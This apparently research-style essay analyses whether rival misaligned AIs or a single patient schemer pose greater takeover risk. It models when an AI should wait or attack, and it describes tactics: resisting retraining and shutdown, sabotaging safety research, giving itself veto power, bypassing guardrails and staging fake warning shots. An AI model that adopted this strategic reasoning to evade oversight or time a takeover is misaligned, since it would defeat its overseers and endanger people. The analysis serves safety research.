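# Does rivalry among misaligned AIs improve or worsen humanity's odds compared with one patient schemer?

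## The two situations being compared

In an AI takeover, artificial intelligence systems permanently end human control over the world. People who study this risk disagree about whether humanity would be safer facing several hostile AIs that compete with one another or a single one that hides and waits. Some expect competition to push AIs into attacking early and failing, which would alert humans to the danger. Others expect the many attempts to raise the total risk, kill people along the way, and leave the best-hidden AIs still operating.

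### Misalignment, scheming and takeover

AI companies now sell agents, which are systems that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Training shapes an agent's goals and can give it goals that nobody chose. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of real incidents, defines misalignment as any case in which a system's goals differ from the intentions or interests of its developers or deployers. This definition covers many harmless quirks. The dispute over takeover concerns only misaligned AIs that pursue goals their developers did not intend and would not accept.

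The usual reason for expecting some misaligned AIs to seek power is that power helps with many goals. In the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith adds that the AI must be able to plan and carry out its plans, and must care about outcomes far enough ahead for power to be useful. Trying to seize power must also look better to it than its best alternative. That depends on its chance of success, how much it wants what it would gain, how reluctant it is to do what the attempt requires, and how bad failure would be. An AI that is almost sure to succeed can ignore how bad failure would be, but one with a modest chance has to decide when to try.

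A schemer is a misaligned AI that behaves well on purpose so that it can gain power later. *SchemeArena* (2026), a stress test for AI agents, tells its annotators to look for deliberate concealment together with a long-term goal of self-protection or power. In one example, an agent proposes a new "Security Officer" role with a veto over all changes to a system, presents this as a security improvement, and gives itself the job. Much of what researchers now observe is cruder. The coding agents in *Scheming in the wild* bypassed guardrails against deleting files because the guardrails blocked their task, and important files were lost. A patient schemer would avoid such behavior and stay hidden until its chance of success was high.

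Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* uses "takeover" to mean that misaligned AIs seize effectively all power. Power gained through deals with people doesn't count if the AIs largely honour those deals. A takeover attempt is an open or covert bid for that power, and it is premature if the AI's chance of success is still well below what it could have had by waiting. Loss of control is a broader term, which Gruetzemacher (2026), borrowing from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, applies to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control. An AI that has copied itself to a few hidden servers may be out of control in this sense without having taken any power.

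Writers agree less about what counts as a warning shot. In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, titotal (2024) uses the term for failed attacks that alert people to dangerous AI without destroying humanity. *Preparing for a warning shot* uses it for any public display of misalignment short of an existential catastrophe. In the discussion thread *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, one participant would include a flaw that researchers catch during training, if it could bring experts to agree, while another had assumed that only an incident with a death or multimillion-dollar losses would count. A workable definition is a failed attempt or lesser incident that shows people the danger while they can still act.

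Whether people do act after a warning shot is a separate question. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* says that, among other conditions, the event must come early enough and make an impression, and people must blame AI for it and turn against further AI development instead of buying more AI for defence. This report doesn't reserve the term "warning shot" for incidents that meet all these conditions, because then every warning shot would help humanity by definition, and the disagreement about rival AIs is largely about whether failed attacks help.

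### One patient schemer or several rivals

With a lone patient schemer, exactly one misaligned AI has a realistic chance of taking over, and it can choose when to try. It too faces a risk of waiting, meaning a chance per month or year that it loses its opportunity, because its developers may retrain, catch, replace or shut it down.

In the rivalry case, several misaligned AIs of similar ability coexist, and their goals conflict with one another's as well as with ours. Each faces every risk the lone schemer faces, plus the risk that another AI wins first. Rivals need not fight or even communicate. Carlsmith uses the term "uncoordinated power-seeking" for AIs that go rogue independently, without helping one another.

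"Similar ability" has to be defined carefully, because a large enough head start leaves only one AI. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The polarity problem draft*, give a simple test. The leading AI can remove a second AI whenever *A* < *L* + *D*, where *A* is the time the leader needs to prepare an attack, *L* is the time by which the second AI lags behind, and *D* is the time the second AI needs to prepare its defence. If their sample values are read as days, an attack that takes 30 days fails against an AI that lags by 15 and needs 3 for its defence, because the second AI is ready on day 18. If an attack takes 6 days and the lag is 60, the leader finishes long before the second AI can start on its defence, so people face one AI even though two were being developed. Rivals are therefore AIs close enough in time and strength that none can eliminate the rest at will. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*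 (2026) calls such a world an "AI-oligopoly" and distinguishes it from a world of countless AIs, where economics and evolution would describe events better than the strategy of a few players.

### Two ways to measure humanity's odds

"Humanity's odds" can mean the chance that people keep control in the end, or how many people die on the way, whoever ends up in charge. These measures differ because a takeover would not necessarily kill everyone, and a failed attempt can also cause deaths. Redwood Research's notes, which their author calls very speculative, estimate that a takeover would kill around half of all people now living in expectation, with around a 25 percent chance that nobody survives.

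The two measures can rank the situations differently, as an invented example shows. Suppose a lone schemer waits, makes one attempt, and has a 40 percent chance of success. By then it is so strong that it has little need to kill, and 30 percent of humanity dies if it wins. No one dies if it fails. Expected deaths are 0.40 × 0.30, or 12 percent of humanity. Now suppose that rivals attack early and the chance that any of them ever succeeds is only 20 percent. The winner is weaker when it strikes and kills 60 percent of humanity, which adds 0.20 × 0.60, or 12 percent, to expected deaths. Failed attacks add another 1 percent. With rivals, people keep control in 80 percent of cases instead of 60, but expected deaths are 13 percent of humanity instead of 12.

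The figures are made up, but the reasons behind them are plausible. Redwood Research thinks mass killing is more likely when the AIs are less powerful, because they would find it harder to take over without it. It also thinks that having many rogue AIs raises the chance that at least one would benefit from something like a pandemic. How to weigh the two measures depends on values. Someone concerned mainly with the long-run future will care most about control, because its loss is permanent, while someone who cares most about people now alive has more reason to look at the deaths.

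Both measures also need an end point. A patient schemer may wait ten years before acting, so a count that stopped in year nine would make it look safe. It makes sense to stop counting once either an AI has taken over or people have gained a lasting ability to find and remove misaligned AIs.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Each rival in this comparison should be as able as the lone schemer and should improve at the same pace. Otherwise, someone who imagines a brilliant schemer and clumsy rivals will conclude that rivalry is safer only because the rivals are less able. With equal ability, four rivals together have more hostile labour and computing power than one schemer. We could instead fix the total and give each rival a quarter of it, but the rivals would then fail more often simply because they were weaker, and we would learn little about rivalry.

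Human defences also have to start out the same in both situations, with the same monitoring, computer security and power to switch systems off. They can differ later, because what people learn from an attack, and what they do about it, is part of the outcome.

The remaining condition is that no capable and trustworthy AI is on humanity's side. This may well be wrong as a forecast, but it is needed to isolate the effect of rivalry, as a thought experiment by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein shows. They suppose that one in ten superintelligent AIs shares humanity's values. If a single AI ends up in charge, people have a 10 percent chance of a friendly ruler. If a large population of AIs shares power, about a tenth of them are humanity's advocates. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein judge the large population safer on balance. But if no AIs are friendly, the single ruler and every member of the population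 are hostile, so the argument from having advocates no longer applies. Two of their other points still do. People might gain some influence as a junior partner in a coalition, as small states do, and they might also die as civilian casualties of a long conflict between AIs.

Other authors also rely on friendly AIs. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* predicts that a world of many AIs would keep a rogue one in check, provided that a large enough share of the others are aligned and attack is not much easier than defence. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a scenario exercise in Washington in which an AI went conspicuously rogue and the players responded by unplugging every server in the world. Locking things down took them some months, and they still lost to a very capable AI that was hiding on a few computers. The post's author notes that the shutdown had also removed every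 AI that might have competed with it. Friendly AIs could help against one schemer or ten, so a comparison that includes them mostly measures how many friendly AIs there are. The comparison can still include simpler tools as part of human defences. Carlsmith thinks that systems without long-term goals, such as a program that looks for backdoors in code, could plausibly help to constrain powerful agents.

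### Hard cases

A thousand copies of one model may be one schemer or a thousand rivals, depending on how they are counted. Carlsmith's older definition treats copies as a single agent if they share a lineage and work towards the same state of the world. The simpler definition he now leans towards counts each copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, as a separate AI. The older definition works better for this question because whether copies compete depends on their goals. Copies that all want the same future are one schemer, while copies that each want power for themselves are rivals, which Carlsmith compares to clones of a psychopathic egoist.

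There is a little evidence about how agents from a single developer behave together. In a 2026 incident, a swarm of OpenAI agents shared exploits through a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports no evidence that any agent tried to alert anyone or stop the others, which looks more like one team than like rivals. But the Foundation cautions that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the ones that might have objected may never have seen it.

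Two successive versions of one model are harder to classify. If an update leaves the goals intact, the new version pursues what the old one did, and the two count as one schemer. If retraining changes the goals, the old version loses its chance to achieve its own when its successor takes over its work, so the two are rivals, at least while they overlap. The newer version is usually more capable. If the gap is large, the two fail the test of similar ability, and the successor is better thought of as part of the risk the older model takes by waiting.

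Models from two companies are the standard case of rivals, provided that both are misaligned and want different things. Carlsmith points out that companies with notably different training methods are less likely to fail together, so the second company's model may turn out to be trustworthy. The comparison would then not apply, because it assumes that both models are misaligned. Two misaligned models may also agree to divide what they gain, and if that agreement held, they would be a single schemer for most purposes.

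A lone schemer that expects a rival next year has no competitor yet, but it has the same reasons to act as a schemer that does. *Will an overconfident AGI mistakenly expect to conquer the world* (2023) describes the pressure on an AI to move before others with different values try to conquer the world, and an AI can face that pressure before the others exist. So a schemer is free to choose its moment only if it has no rival and expects none. The case is also useful because it includes the pressure to attack early without the extra attackers, whereas ordinary rivalry brings both.

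### The two arguments

The case for rivalry can be called the argument from early failure. titotal gives a version that relies heavily on overconfidence, in which, among many scheming AIs, the one that most overrates its chances attacks first. Rivalry gives each AI a deadline, because another AI may destroy it if it waits too long. The premises of a version centred on rivalry are as follows.

1. A lone schemer loses little by waiting, so it attacks only when its chance of success is high.
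2. Rivals lose more by waiting, because another AI may win first.
3. At least one rival therefore makes a premature attempt.
4. That attempt will probably fail and leave people in control.
5. People learn from the failure and make later attempts much less likely to succeed.
6. So people are more likely to keep control against rivals than against a lone patient schemer.

The case against rivalry can be called the argument from accumulating risk, and it has several sources. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists the continuous risk of takeover attempts among the objections to a world of many AIs. Redwood Research points out that failed attempts can cause deaths. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* expresses doubt that any incident will bring an adequate response.

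1. Rivals make more takeover attempts than a lone schemer does.
2. Each attempt has some chance of success, and a single success is enough.
3. Failed attempts and fighting between AIs cause collateral damage, which here means deaths and destruction, even if no AI ever wins.
4. People catch the AIs that are easiest to detect, so those that remain are harder to find.
5. People learn too little from the failures, or too late, to make up for this.
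6. So humanity's odds are worse against rivals than against a lone patient schemer.

The two arguments conflict at their fifth premises, which disagree about how much people learn from a failed attack. The third premise of the argument from accumulating risk is compatible with the argument from early failure, whose conclusion is only about control. Someone could accept both that premise and the argument from early failure, and conclude that with rivals, humanity would be more likely to keep control but more people would die.

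## When a lone misaligned AI gains by waiting

The argument from early failure assumes that a lone schemer can wait without hurting its prospects. For a real one, that depends on how fast its chances of success improve and how likely it is to lose its opportunity in the meantime.

### The waiting rule

An attempt at time *t* would succeed with probability *p*(*t*), and an AI that waits risks losing its opportunity at a rate *h*, which we assume for now is constant. The AI still has its opportunity at time *t* with probability e^(−*ht*). If it cares only about winning, it should choose the *t* that maximizes *p*(*t*) × e^(−*ht*). The derivative of that product is zero where *p*′(*t*)/*p*(*t*) = *h*, so the AI gains by waiting as long as its chance of success grows proportionally faster than *h*.

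A schemer will accept a large risk to turn a poor chance of success into a good one, but only a small risk to improve a chance that is already good. Suppose that waiting a month would raise its chance from 20 percent to 99 percent, and call the risk of losing the opportunity during that month *q*. Attacking now has a 0.20 chance of success and waiting has a (1 − *q*) × 0.99 chance, so waiting is better unless *q* exceeds about 80 percent. If the AI already had a 95 percent chance and could reach 99, it should wait only if *q* is below about 4 percent.

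A continuous version shows when the AI stops waiting. Suppose its chance of success, *p*, starts at 5 percent, and its odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) grow at an invented rate of 20 percent a month. Then the proportional growth rate of *p* is 0.2 × (1 − *p*), which shrinks as *p* nears 1, and the AI attacks once *p* reaches 1 − *h*/0.2. The results are as follows.

| Risk of waiting, per month | Chance of success when it attacks | Months it waits | Chance it still has its opportunity by then | Overall chance of takeover |
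|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 98% | 33 | 85% | 83% |
| 2% | 90% | 26 | 60% | 54% |
| 5% | 75% | 20 | 36% | 27% |
| 10% | 50% | 15 | 23% | 11% |
| 15% | 25% | 9 | 25% | 6% |

With a risk of 10 percent a month, the AI attacks with a 50 percent chance of success, although waiting could have raised that chance above 90 percent. The attempt is premature as defined earlier, but it is also the AI's best choice. The last column falls as the risk rises, whatever the shape of *p*(*t*), because a higher risk makes the AI less likely to reach any given attack date. So a lone schemer in a hurry is less dangerous than the same schemer with time to spare, at least if nothing equally hostile replaces it when it fails.

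The simple form of the rule depends only on how fast the AI's chances are improving now. If its chances are flat this year but it expects a jump next January, it has to compare acting now with waiting for the jump. If waiting carries a 2 percent risk each month, the AI would wait through the flat year as long as the jump multiplied its chance of success by more than about 1.27.

Waiting also may not raise *p*. A finished model's weights stay the same unless its developers train it further. Its chances improve if people run more copies of it, give it wider access or stop checking its work, but they get worse if monitoring and computer security improve faster than these opportunities grow. An AI that expects this has no reason to wait, even if its risk of being caught or replaced is tiny.

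### What a schemer can lose without any rival

Continued training is probably the largest danger to an AI that waits. Developers who keep training a model may change its goals without intending to, or even noticing. It would hardly matter to people if one unintended goal replaced another, but the AI would no longer pursue the goal it had been waiting to achieve.

The standard reply is that a schemer can protect its goals by performing well. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) calls this the goal-guarding hypothesis. It holds that a model that works for high reward during training will end up with goals it would want promoted in the future, more so than if it hadn't worked for reward. The reasoning is that training corrects whatever led to low reward, so a model that already scores well leaves little to correct. But if the goal makes no difference to the score, there is also no training pressure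 to preserve it, and an update that improves some other skill could shift it by accident.

An AI might try to steer its own training updates, which researchers call gradient hacking. This looks very difficult, though a superhuman AI could perhaps manage it. The timing of a takeover attempt depends on whether an AI learns to do this before or after it has a realistic chance of success. If it learns before, training doesn't make waiting any riskier, and the AI can let its developers make it stronger. If it learns after, the first schemers with a real chance of taking over will also be under the most pressure to act on it, and they may still have many of the blind spots of current models.

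*Scheming AIs* points out that discussions of goal-guarding sometimes assume people can modify a model during training but not after deployment. Under that assumption, waiting is easy for the AI because it only has to behave until release. The assumption doesn't hold for a model whose developers keep updating it after release.

People may shut down an AI because they grow suspicious of it, or for reasons unrelated to its behaviour, such as the company running out of money or new management dropping the project. Such events are probably rarer than training updates, but good behaviour does little to prevent them, so waiting is likely to remain somewhat risky while the AI depends on its developers.

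The remaining danger is a newer model. *Making deals with early schemers* (Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, Redwood Research, 2025) illustrates this with a fictional case. In March 2028 a misaligned model called CoCo-Q does nearly all of an AI company's software engineering. It would like to seize power but knows it can't. It finds security holes in its data centre, but none leads to a plan good enough to justify the risk of getting caught. So it does its work, sabotages some safety research, and never attempts a takeover. In December the company deploys CoCo-R, another misaligned model, which can do all of the company's AI research and eventually takes over.

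If CoCo-Q waits, it gets nothing unless CoCo-R happens to share its goals. Redwood Research considers three ways an early schemer could still benefit from a successor's victory. The successor might have similar goals by default, but that would not help an AI that wants power for itself, and developers could make it less likely by changing the training data between generations. The successor might reward the early schemer for its help, although the two cannot agree on terms in advance. Or the early schemer might secretly shape the successor's training. Redwood Research doubts that this would work well, because the developer failed to give the early schemer the goals it intended, and the schemer would have to do better in secret.

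A planned replacement also differs from a constant risk because it has a date. An AI that knows the date can wait until just before it and then act, however small its chance of success. By the simple rule, even a 1 percent chance is better than certain retirement. CoCo-Q's restraint makes sense only if a failed attempt would be worse for it than retirement, for example because it could cast suspicion on a like-minded successor.

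### Whether an AI would mind its goals changing

So far a changed goal has counted as a total loss, but if the new goal resembles the old one, the AI may place some value on a later victory by its altered self. In the earlier example, waiting a month raised the chance of success from 20 to 99 percent, and was better than attacking now only if the risk of being altered was below about 80 percent. Suppose that risk is 90 percent, but the original AI values its altered self's prospects at 15 percent of a victory, allowing for the chance that the altered AI never wins. Waiting is then worth 0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.15, or about 0.23, compared with 0.20 for attacking now.

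If the AI's goals drift gradually, it can treat the drift as another rate of loss. If each month it values what its future self would do with power 4 percent less, that 4 percent is added to *h*. In the table's second row, where *h* is 2 percent, this would lower the chance of success at which the AI attacks from 90 percent to 70.

An AI may not be able to carry out such a plan, however. It might accept a small change in its goals in return for greater ability, and judge that two or three more would be acceptable too. But after the first change, a slightly different AI makes the next decision, and it compares the next change with its new goals rather than the original ones. The original AI would need to make its later versions stop at the limit it set, and it is hard to see how a model in training could do that.

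Early AIs might not have fixed goals, or might not care whether their current goals persist. In that case, the threat of retraining would not push them to rebel early. But such AIs would also be less likely to spend years hiding in order to achieve their goals.

### Saklakov's model

The waiting rule assigns no value to anything short of victory. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that also values its ordinary work. At each time step, the AI receives one unit of reward if it is still running, and there is a fixed probability that people shut it down. It can instead confront them, take a one-time loss of reward, and then run forever with no risk of shutdown. A discount factor sets how much the AI values later rewards. At 0.99, a reward one step later counts for 1 percent less.

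With that discount factor and a shutdown chance of 1 percent per step, the value of staying obedient is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or 50.25 units. The value of confrontation is 0.99/(1 − 0.99), or 99 units, before subtracting the AI's losses from fighting. The AI therefore attacks if those losses are less than 48.75 units.

A more short-sighted AI gains less from lasting security. Saklakov finds that with a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10 percent chance of shutdown per step, it would accept a loss of at most about 3.7 units to fight. With a discount factor of 0.5, it would not fight even if fighting lost it nothing, despite a 50 percent chance of shutdown at every step. The word "patient" can therefore mislead here, because caring about the distant future makes an AI more willing to attack. Whether it also makes the AI delay the attack is a separate question.

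In Saklakov's model, a lone misaligned AI does best to attack immediately or not at all. Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds and that its cost never changes, so waiting brings a few more units of reward but exposes the AI to the risk of shutdown. He acknowledges in a footnote that the analysis would be more complex if waiting improved the AI's chances, as a patient schemer expects it to.

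Both assumptions can be relaxed. If a failed attack leaves the AI with nothing, an attack with success chance *s* is worth 99 × *s*, which exceeds 50.25 only if *s* is above about 51 percent. If fighting also uses up 10 units whether the AI wins or loses, the threshold rises to about 61 percent.

If the AI's chance of success also rises, from 60 percent today to 90 percent in 20 steps, and we ignore the cost of fighting, attacking today is worth 59 units. Discounting and shutdown risk together reduce the later attack to 67 percent of its value at that time, or about 60 units. The AI also collects about 17 units of reward while it waits. Waiting is therefore worth about 76 units in total, so an AI that would otherwise have attacked today becomes a patient schemer.

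In Saklakov's model, people can also act. If they know the AI would gain from fighting, they do best to shut it down first, so no stable peace is possible. This result assumes that each side knows the other's incentives. A schemer depends on hiding its incentives, and the model doesn't cover one that has succeeded.

The 51 percent threshold depends on the value of obedience, which in Carlsmith's terms is the AI's best alternative to takeover. An attack is worthwhile when its chance of success, *s*, exceeds (*B* − *L*)/(*W* − *L*), where *B* is the value of obedience, *W* the value of winning and *L* the value of failing. Saklakov's numbers are *B* = 50.25, *W* = 99 and *L* = 0, which give 51 percent. If the AI values failure at −20 instead, the threshold rises to 59 percent.

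*W* depends on what kind of takeover is available. An AI that could win today only by wrecking the power plants and chip factories it needs may prefer to wait for a less destructive method, even when its chance of winning has stopped rising. Reluctance to do what an attack requires, such as killing people, can also make it wait. The bare waiting rule leaves out both reasons.

### Trading or confessing instead

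A misaligned AI has options besides hiding and attacking. It could offer people something in exchange for what it wants, or ask for legal rights and use them. It could also argue openly for its goals, and its writing might keep influencing people after it is deleted. Most people have goals that others don't share, yet never think of conquering the world. An AI of roughly human ability that would probably lose a fight has similar reasons to try something more modest than a takeover.

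An AI that openly asks for something its developers never intended has shown them a fault, and they are likely to train the fault away or replace the model. Honesty would then make waiting much riskier for the AI. To make negotiation attractive, developers would have to promise either not to respond that way or to compensate the AI for what they learn.

Redwood Research proposes paying a misaligned AI to cooperate. The developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests, since an AI is not a legal person and can't enforce a contract. Most of the money would probably stay in escrow until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. In return, the AI would demonstrate its misalignment, report the security holes it knows about, disclose any signals it could use to collude with other copies, and stop sabotaging safety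 research. CoCo-Q might accept because its alternatives are poor. Redwood Research intends the offer for AIs with at most about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future.

Stronger AIs are much harder to win over with a deal. Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *Linkpost*, accepts that AIs powerful enough to take over probably won't want one. Suppose an AI thinks a human promise has a 50 percent chance of being kept, and it values resources in proportion to their amount. If its chance of takeover is 1 percent, it should accept an offer of 5 percent of everything, because that offer is worth 2.5 percent to it. Even 5 percent is an enormous amount to give away. If its chance of takeover were 40 percent, the same AI would want more than 80 percent of everything.

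Some schemers may not value resources in that way. If a small share of resources would give an AI 90 percent of what it wants, the uncertain promise is worth 45 percent of a victory, and the AI should accept the deal even if it has a 40 percent chance of winning. A comment on *Making deals with early schemers* says the case for deals is extremely strong because schemers with such limited wants are possible. The comment also suggests using an AI's acceptance as evidence that it was scheming, so that researchers can study scheming and look for training methods that make it less common.

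Trust is the main obstacle to a deal. Researchers sometimes teach models false facts, so an AI has reason to wonder whether an offer is real. It may also reveal a secret during negotiations and then forget the conversation, while the people it spoke to remember. A bigger offer can make up for some doubt, but an implausibly big one creates more. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours deals that both sides can complete and verify soon, which would avoid part of this problem because they don't rely on a promise about the distant future.

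A deal that worked would give people much of the benefit of a warning shot without an attack. But a confession alone might not persuade sceptics, since a model that isn't misaligned could also produce one. The security holes the model reports would be easier to check.

### How patient a lone schemer would be

Yampolskiy, in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, describes the extreme case. A hostile AI gathers resources, knowledge and influence for years or decades, and because it may be immortal it has no need to hurry. This argument depends almost entirely on immortality. An AI with a 5 percent risk per year of losing its opportunity has only a 37 percent chance of still having it after 20 years, so it should attack near the start if its chance of success then is better than 37 percent. At the 2 percent a month in the table's second row, the chance that the opportunity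 lasts 20 years is below 1 percent.

So waiting for decades makes sense only for an AI that has already escaped most of the dangers above, perhaps by keeping copies where nobody can retrain or delete them. Such an AI could keep waiting even with a 99.9 percent chance of success, because it would have almost no reason to hurry. People would see nothing unusual during that time, although their chance of keeping control would already be close to zero.

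A model that a company expects to replace within a year may attack before then even if its odds of success are modest, take a deal if it trusts the offer, or do nothing and lose its chance, as CoCo-Q did. It may also sabotage safety work in the hope of helping a like-minded successor, which could be the most harmful thing it does.

This assumes the AI correctly works out when to act. Early systems may be erratic, with some breaking out too early and others waiting too long. Even if any AI with a real chance of defeating humanity must reason well in general, it could be excellent at engineering and strategy but reason badly about its own future versions, because developers have little reason to train that skill. It could also misjudge its odds of success.

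The first premise of the argument from early failure therefore needs a condition. A lone schemer waits for a high chance of success if the risk of waiting is small compared with how fast its chances improve. A schemer that has secured itself against its developers probably meets that condition, but one whose company often retrains it and will soon replace it may not, even without a rival adding to the risk.

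## How rivals can make an AI attack early

An AI that would otherwise wait may attack early if it has rivals, because one of them might take over first and leave it with no chance. It may do so even when it correctly judges that its plan will probably fail.

### Twenty AIs with poor plans

Suppose twenty companies have each built a misaligned AI, and each AI has a takeover plan with a 20 percent chance of success. In another month, each AI would have a perfect plan. If one AI waits out the month while the other 19 attack, it can use its perfect plan only if all 19 fail. If the attempts are independent, the chance of that is 0.8^19, or about 1.4 percent. An AI that attacks before the others has a 20 percent chance of success, about fourteen times as high.

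The example assumes that the AIs can't agree to hold back. It also assumes that the companies are close competitors, because an AI that reached this level a month before the rest could perfect its plan before any of them had one. Finally, it assumes that each AI knows roughly how far along the others are. The pressure to attack early would therefore be greater if companies published their progress than if they kept it secret.

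Even so, the comparison slightly favors attacking early, because it is between attacking first and attacking last. If all twenty AIs reason alike, they attack on the same day, and each has only about a 5 percent chance of being the first to succeed. The table shows an AI's chance of ending up in control, depending on how many AIs there are and what the others do. A failed attack eliminates an AI, and if all the AIs wait, each is equally likely to win.

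| Number of AIs | Others wait, it attacks now | Others wait, it waits too | Others attack now, it joins them | Others attack now, it waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 50% | 18% | 80% |
| 4 | 20% | 25% | 15% | 51% |
| 10 | 20% | 10% | 9% | 13% |
| 20 | 20% | 5% | 5% | 1.4% |

With two or four AIs, waiting is better whatever the others do, so having a rival is not enough to make an AI attack early. With ten, an AI should attack if the others wait and wait if they attack, because if they attack and fail, it has no rivals left. With twenty, attacking is always better. On these numbers, attacking becomes the better choice against patient rivals once there are more than five AIs, and the better choice whatever the rivals do once there are thirteen or more.

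The table leaves out how people respond to a failed attack. If they tightened security everywhere, an AI that had waited would be worse off when its rivals failed as well as when they succeeded. This might make even two AIs attack early, but only if the effect were large. With one rival about to attack, waiting remains better unless the tighter security cuts the later plan's chance of success from 100 percent to below about 23 percent.

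### When new competitors keep arriving

The twenty AIs are a fixed group, but companies keep building new models. A simple way to include these newcomers is to write an AI's chance of final victory as *P*(*t*)/*N*(*t*), where *P*(*t*) is the chance that humanity loses if the AI attacks at time *t*, and *N*(*t*) is the effective number of AIs then competing for control, including the attacker. A newcomer with better technology may count as more than one competitor, and one that can't catch up as less than one. The formula assumes that the AIs defeat humanity first and then fight among themselves.

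Suppose that *P* starts at 1 percent and *N* at 1. For a fast-growing AI, *P* doubles every year until it reaches 100 percent, while *N* grows 1.5-fold a year. For a slow-growing AI, the rates are swapped. Their chances of final victory are as follows.

| Years before attacking | Fast-growing AI | Slow-growing AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| 6.6 | 6.8% | 0.15% |
| 8 | 3.9% | 0.1% |

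The fast-growing AI should wait about 6.6 years, until its plan is certain to defeat humanity, and then strike immediately, because further delay only adds competitors. By then it has the equivalent of about 14 rivals. If they are in the same position, none of them has attacked early either, so people would see more than six quiet years and then an attack they can't survive. Rivalry of this kind therefore doesn't support the argument from early failure.

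The same AI might move sooner if it had a quicker plan. If a less thorough plan could reach a 50 percent chance of defeating humanity after three years, the AI's chance of final victory would be about 15 percent, more than twice its chance under the perfect plan. Moving then would be premature, since a later attempt would have been certain to succeed, but people would still have only an even chance of surviving to learn from it.

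The slow-growing AI should attack at once because its chance of final victory falls by a quarter every year. This would be true even if its chance had started at one in a million, so the AIs with the worst prospects are in the greatest hurry. If most misaligned AIs were like this, people would probably see the stream of hopeless attacks that the argument from early failure depends on.

An AI in this position could also try to slow the competition. It might put malware into the systems of other AI companies, or arrange for a competing AI to carry out an attack that kills some people but fails, so that people become wary of new models but keep the ones that seem safe. People who saw the attack would take it for a warning shot, although a hidden schemer had arranged it. Suppose that sabotage in the third year halves the AI's chance of defeating humanity but cuts the yearly growth of *N* from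 a doubling to 1.2-fold. If the AI then waits until its plan is certain to work, in about the thirteenth year, its chance of final victory is 2 percent, twice what it would get by attacking immediately. If the sabotage took until the sixth year, that chance would be only 0.4 percent, and attacking immediately would be better.

### How much rivals shorten the wait

*Can the AI afford to wait?* points out that an AI may be in a hurry even without rivals. Rivals add to the risk it already faces. The waiting rule adds the growth rate of *N* to *h*, the rate at which the AI risks losing its opportunity. In the earlier table, a lone schemer with a 2 percent monthly risk attacked when its chance of success reached 90 percent. If its effective competition also grows by 8 percent a month, it attacks at 50 percent, after 15 months instead of 26.

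In this model, a constant number of competitors affects timing only if one of them might win while the AI waits. Otherwise, being one of twenty equal competitors divides the AI's chance of final victory by twenty on every date, so the best date to attack stays the same. Suppose that each of the 19 rivals has a 2 percent chance of attacking in any month, and that each attack would have a 20 percent chance of success. The added risk is about 19 × 0.02 × 0.20, or 7.6 percent a month, which pushes the AI to attack early almost as strongly as the growing competition did. The rivals face a similar risk from the AI. If one becomes readier to attack, the others have more reason to do the same, even though none of them wanted an early fight.

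Rapid progress across the AI industry does little for a finished model and mostly raises *N*, as other companies release stronger models, so it doesn't much favour the patient, fast-growing case. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported on October 23 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169. On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The two joint leaders had lost first place in less than three weeks. The index doesn't measure any model's chance of taking over the world, but it suggests that a model whose plans depend on being the most capable has little time to use its position.

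### Whether rivals last long enough to matter

All of this assumes that the leading AI can't eliminate the others. Under Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's lag-attack-defence model, the test given earlier, the leader can do so if its attack time is shorter than the follower's lag and defence time combined. They derive this from a timeline. Each AI first goes through a takeoff, the period in which it begins to pursue its own goals and becomes able to attack or defend. If the takeoff lasts *T* days and the attack takes *A* days to prepare, the leader can strike on day *T* + *A*. The follower starts *L* days later and needs *D* days to build its defence, so it is safe from day *L* + *T* + *D*. Since *T* is on both sides of the comparison, it makes no difference whether the takeoff lasts a week or five years, provided that it lasts equally long for both.

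Nobody knows the three remaining numbers, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also work with probabilities. Someone who expects a lag of months, and an attack and defence of only days, might think it 92 percent likely that either the lag or the defence alone lasts longer than the attack. The leader would then have at least a 92 percent chance of being able to eliminate its follower. In the earlier example of a 30-day attack that fails, the leader's chance is only 0.3 percent when each number is uncertain by a few days.

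The advantage of attacking early depends partly on computer security. If a system has many flaws and each side has time to find only one, the defender is safe only if both happen to find the same flaw, so attack is easier than defense when both sides put little effort into the search. A defender with the resources to find and fix nearly all of its flaws has the advantage. AIs that are good at finding flaws might therefore be easy to eliminate soon after takeoff and much harder later.

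Current lags are long enough to matter. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) estimated on December 3 that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, was 93 days behind the best proprietary models, and that Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. If a model 93 days behind needed another ten days to build its defence, the leader could eliminate it with any attack that took less than 103 days. In cybersecurity, which is closer to what an attack would require, Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind. The leading companies are much closer together. In October the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within three points of each other on Epoch's index. So the serious rivals would probably come from a handful of companies, and the many weaker models might add little to the pressure to attack early. These comparisons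 cover released models, though, and a company could have a much stronger one that it hasn't released.

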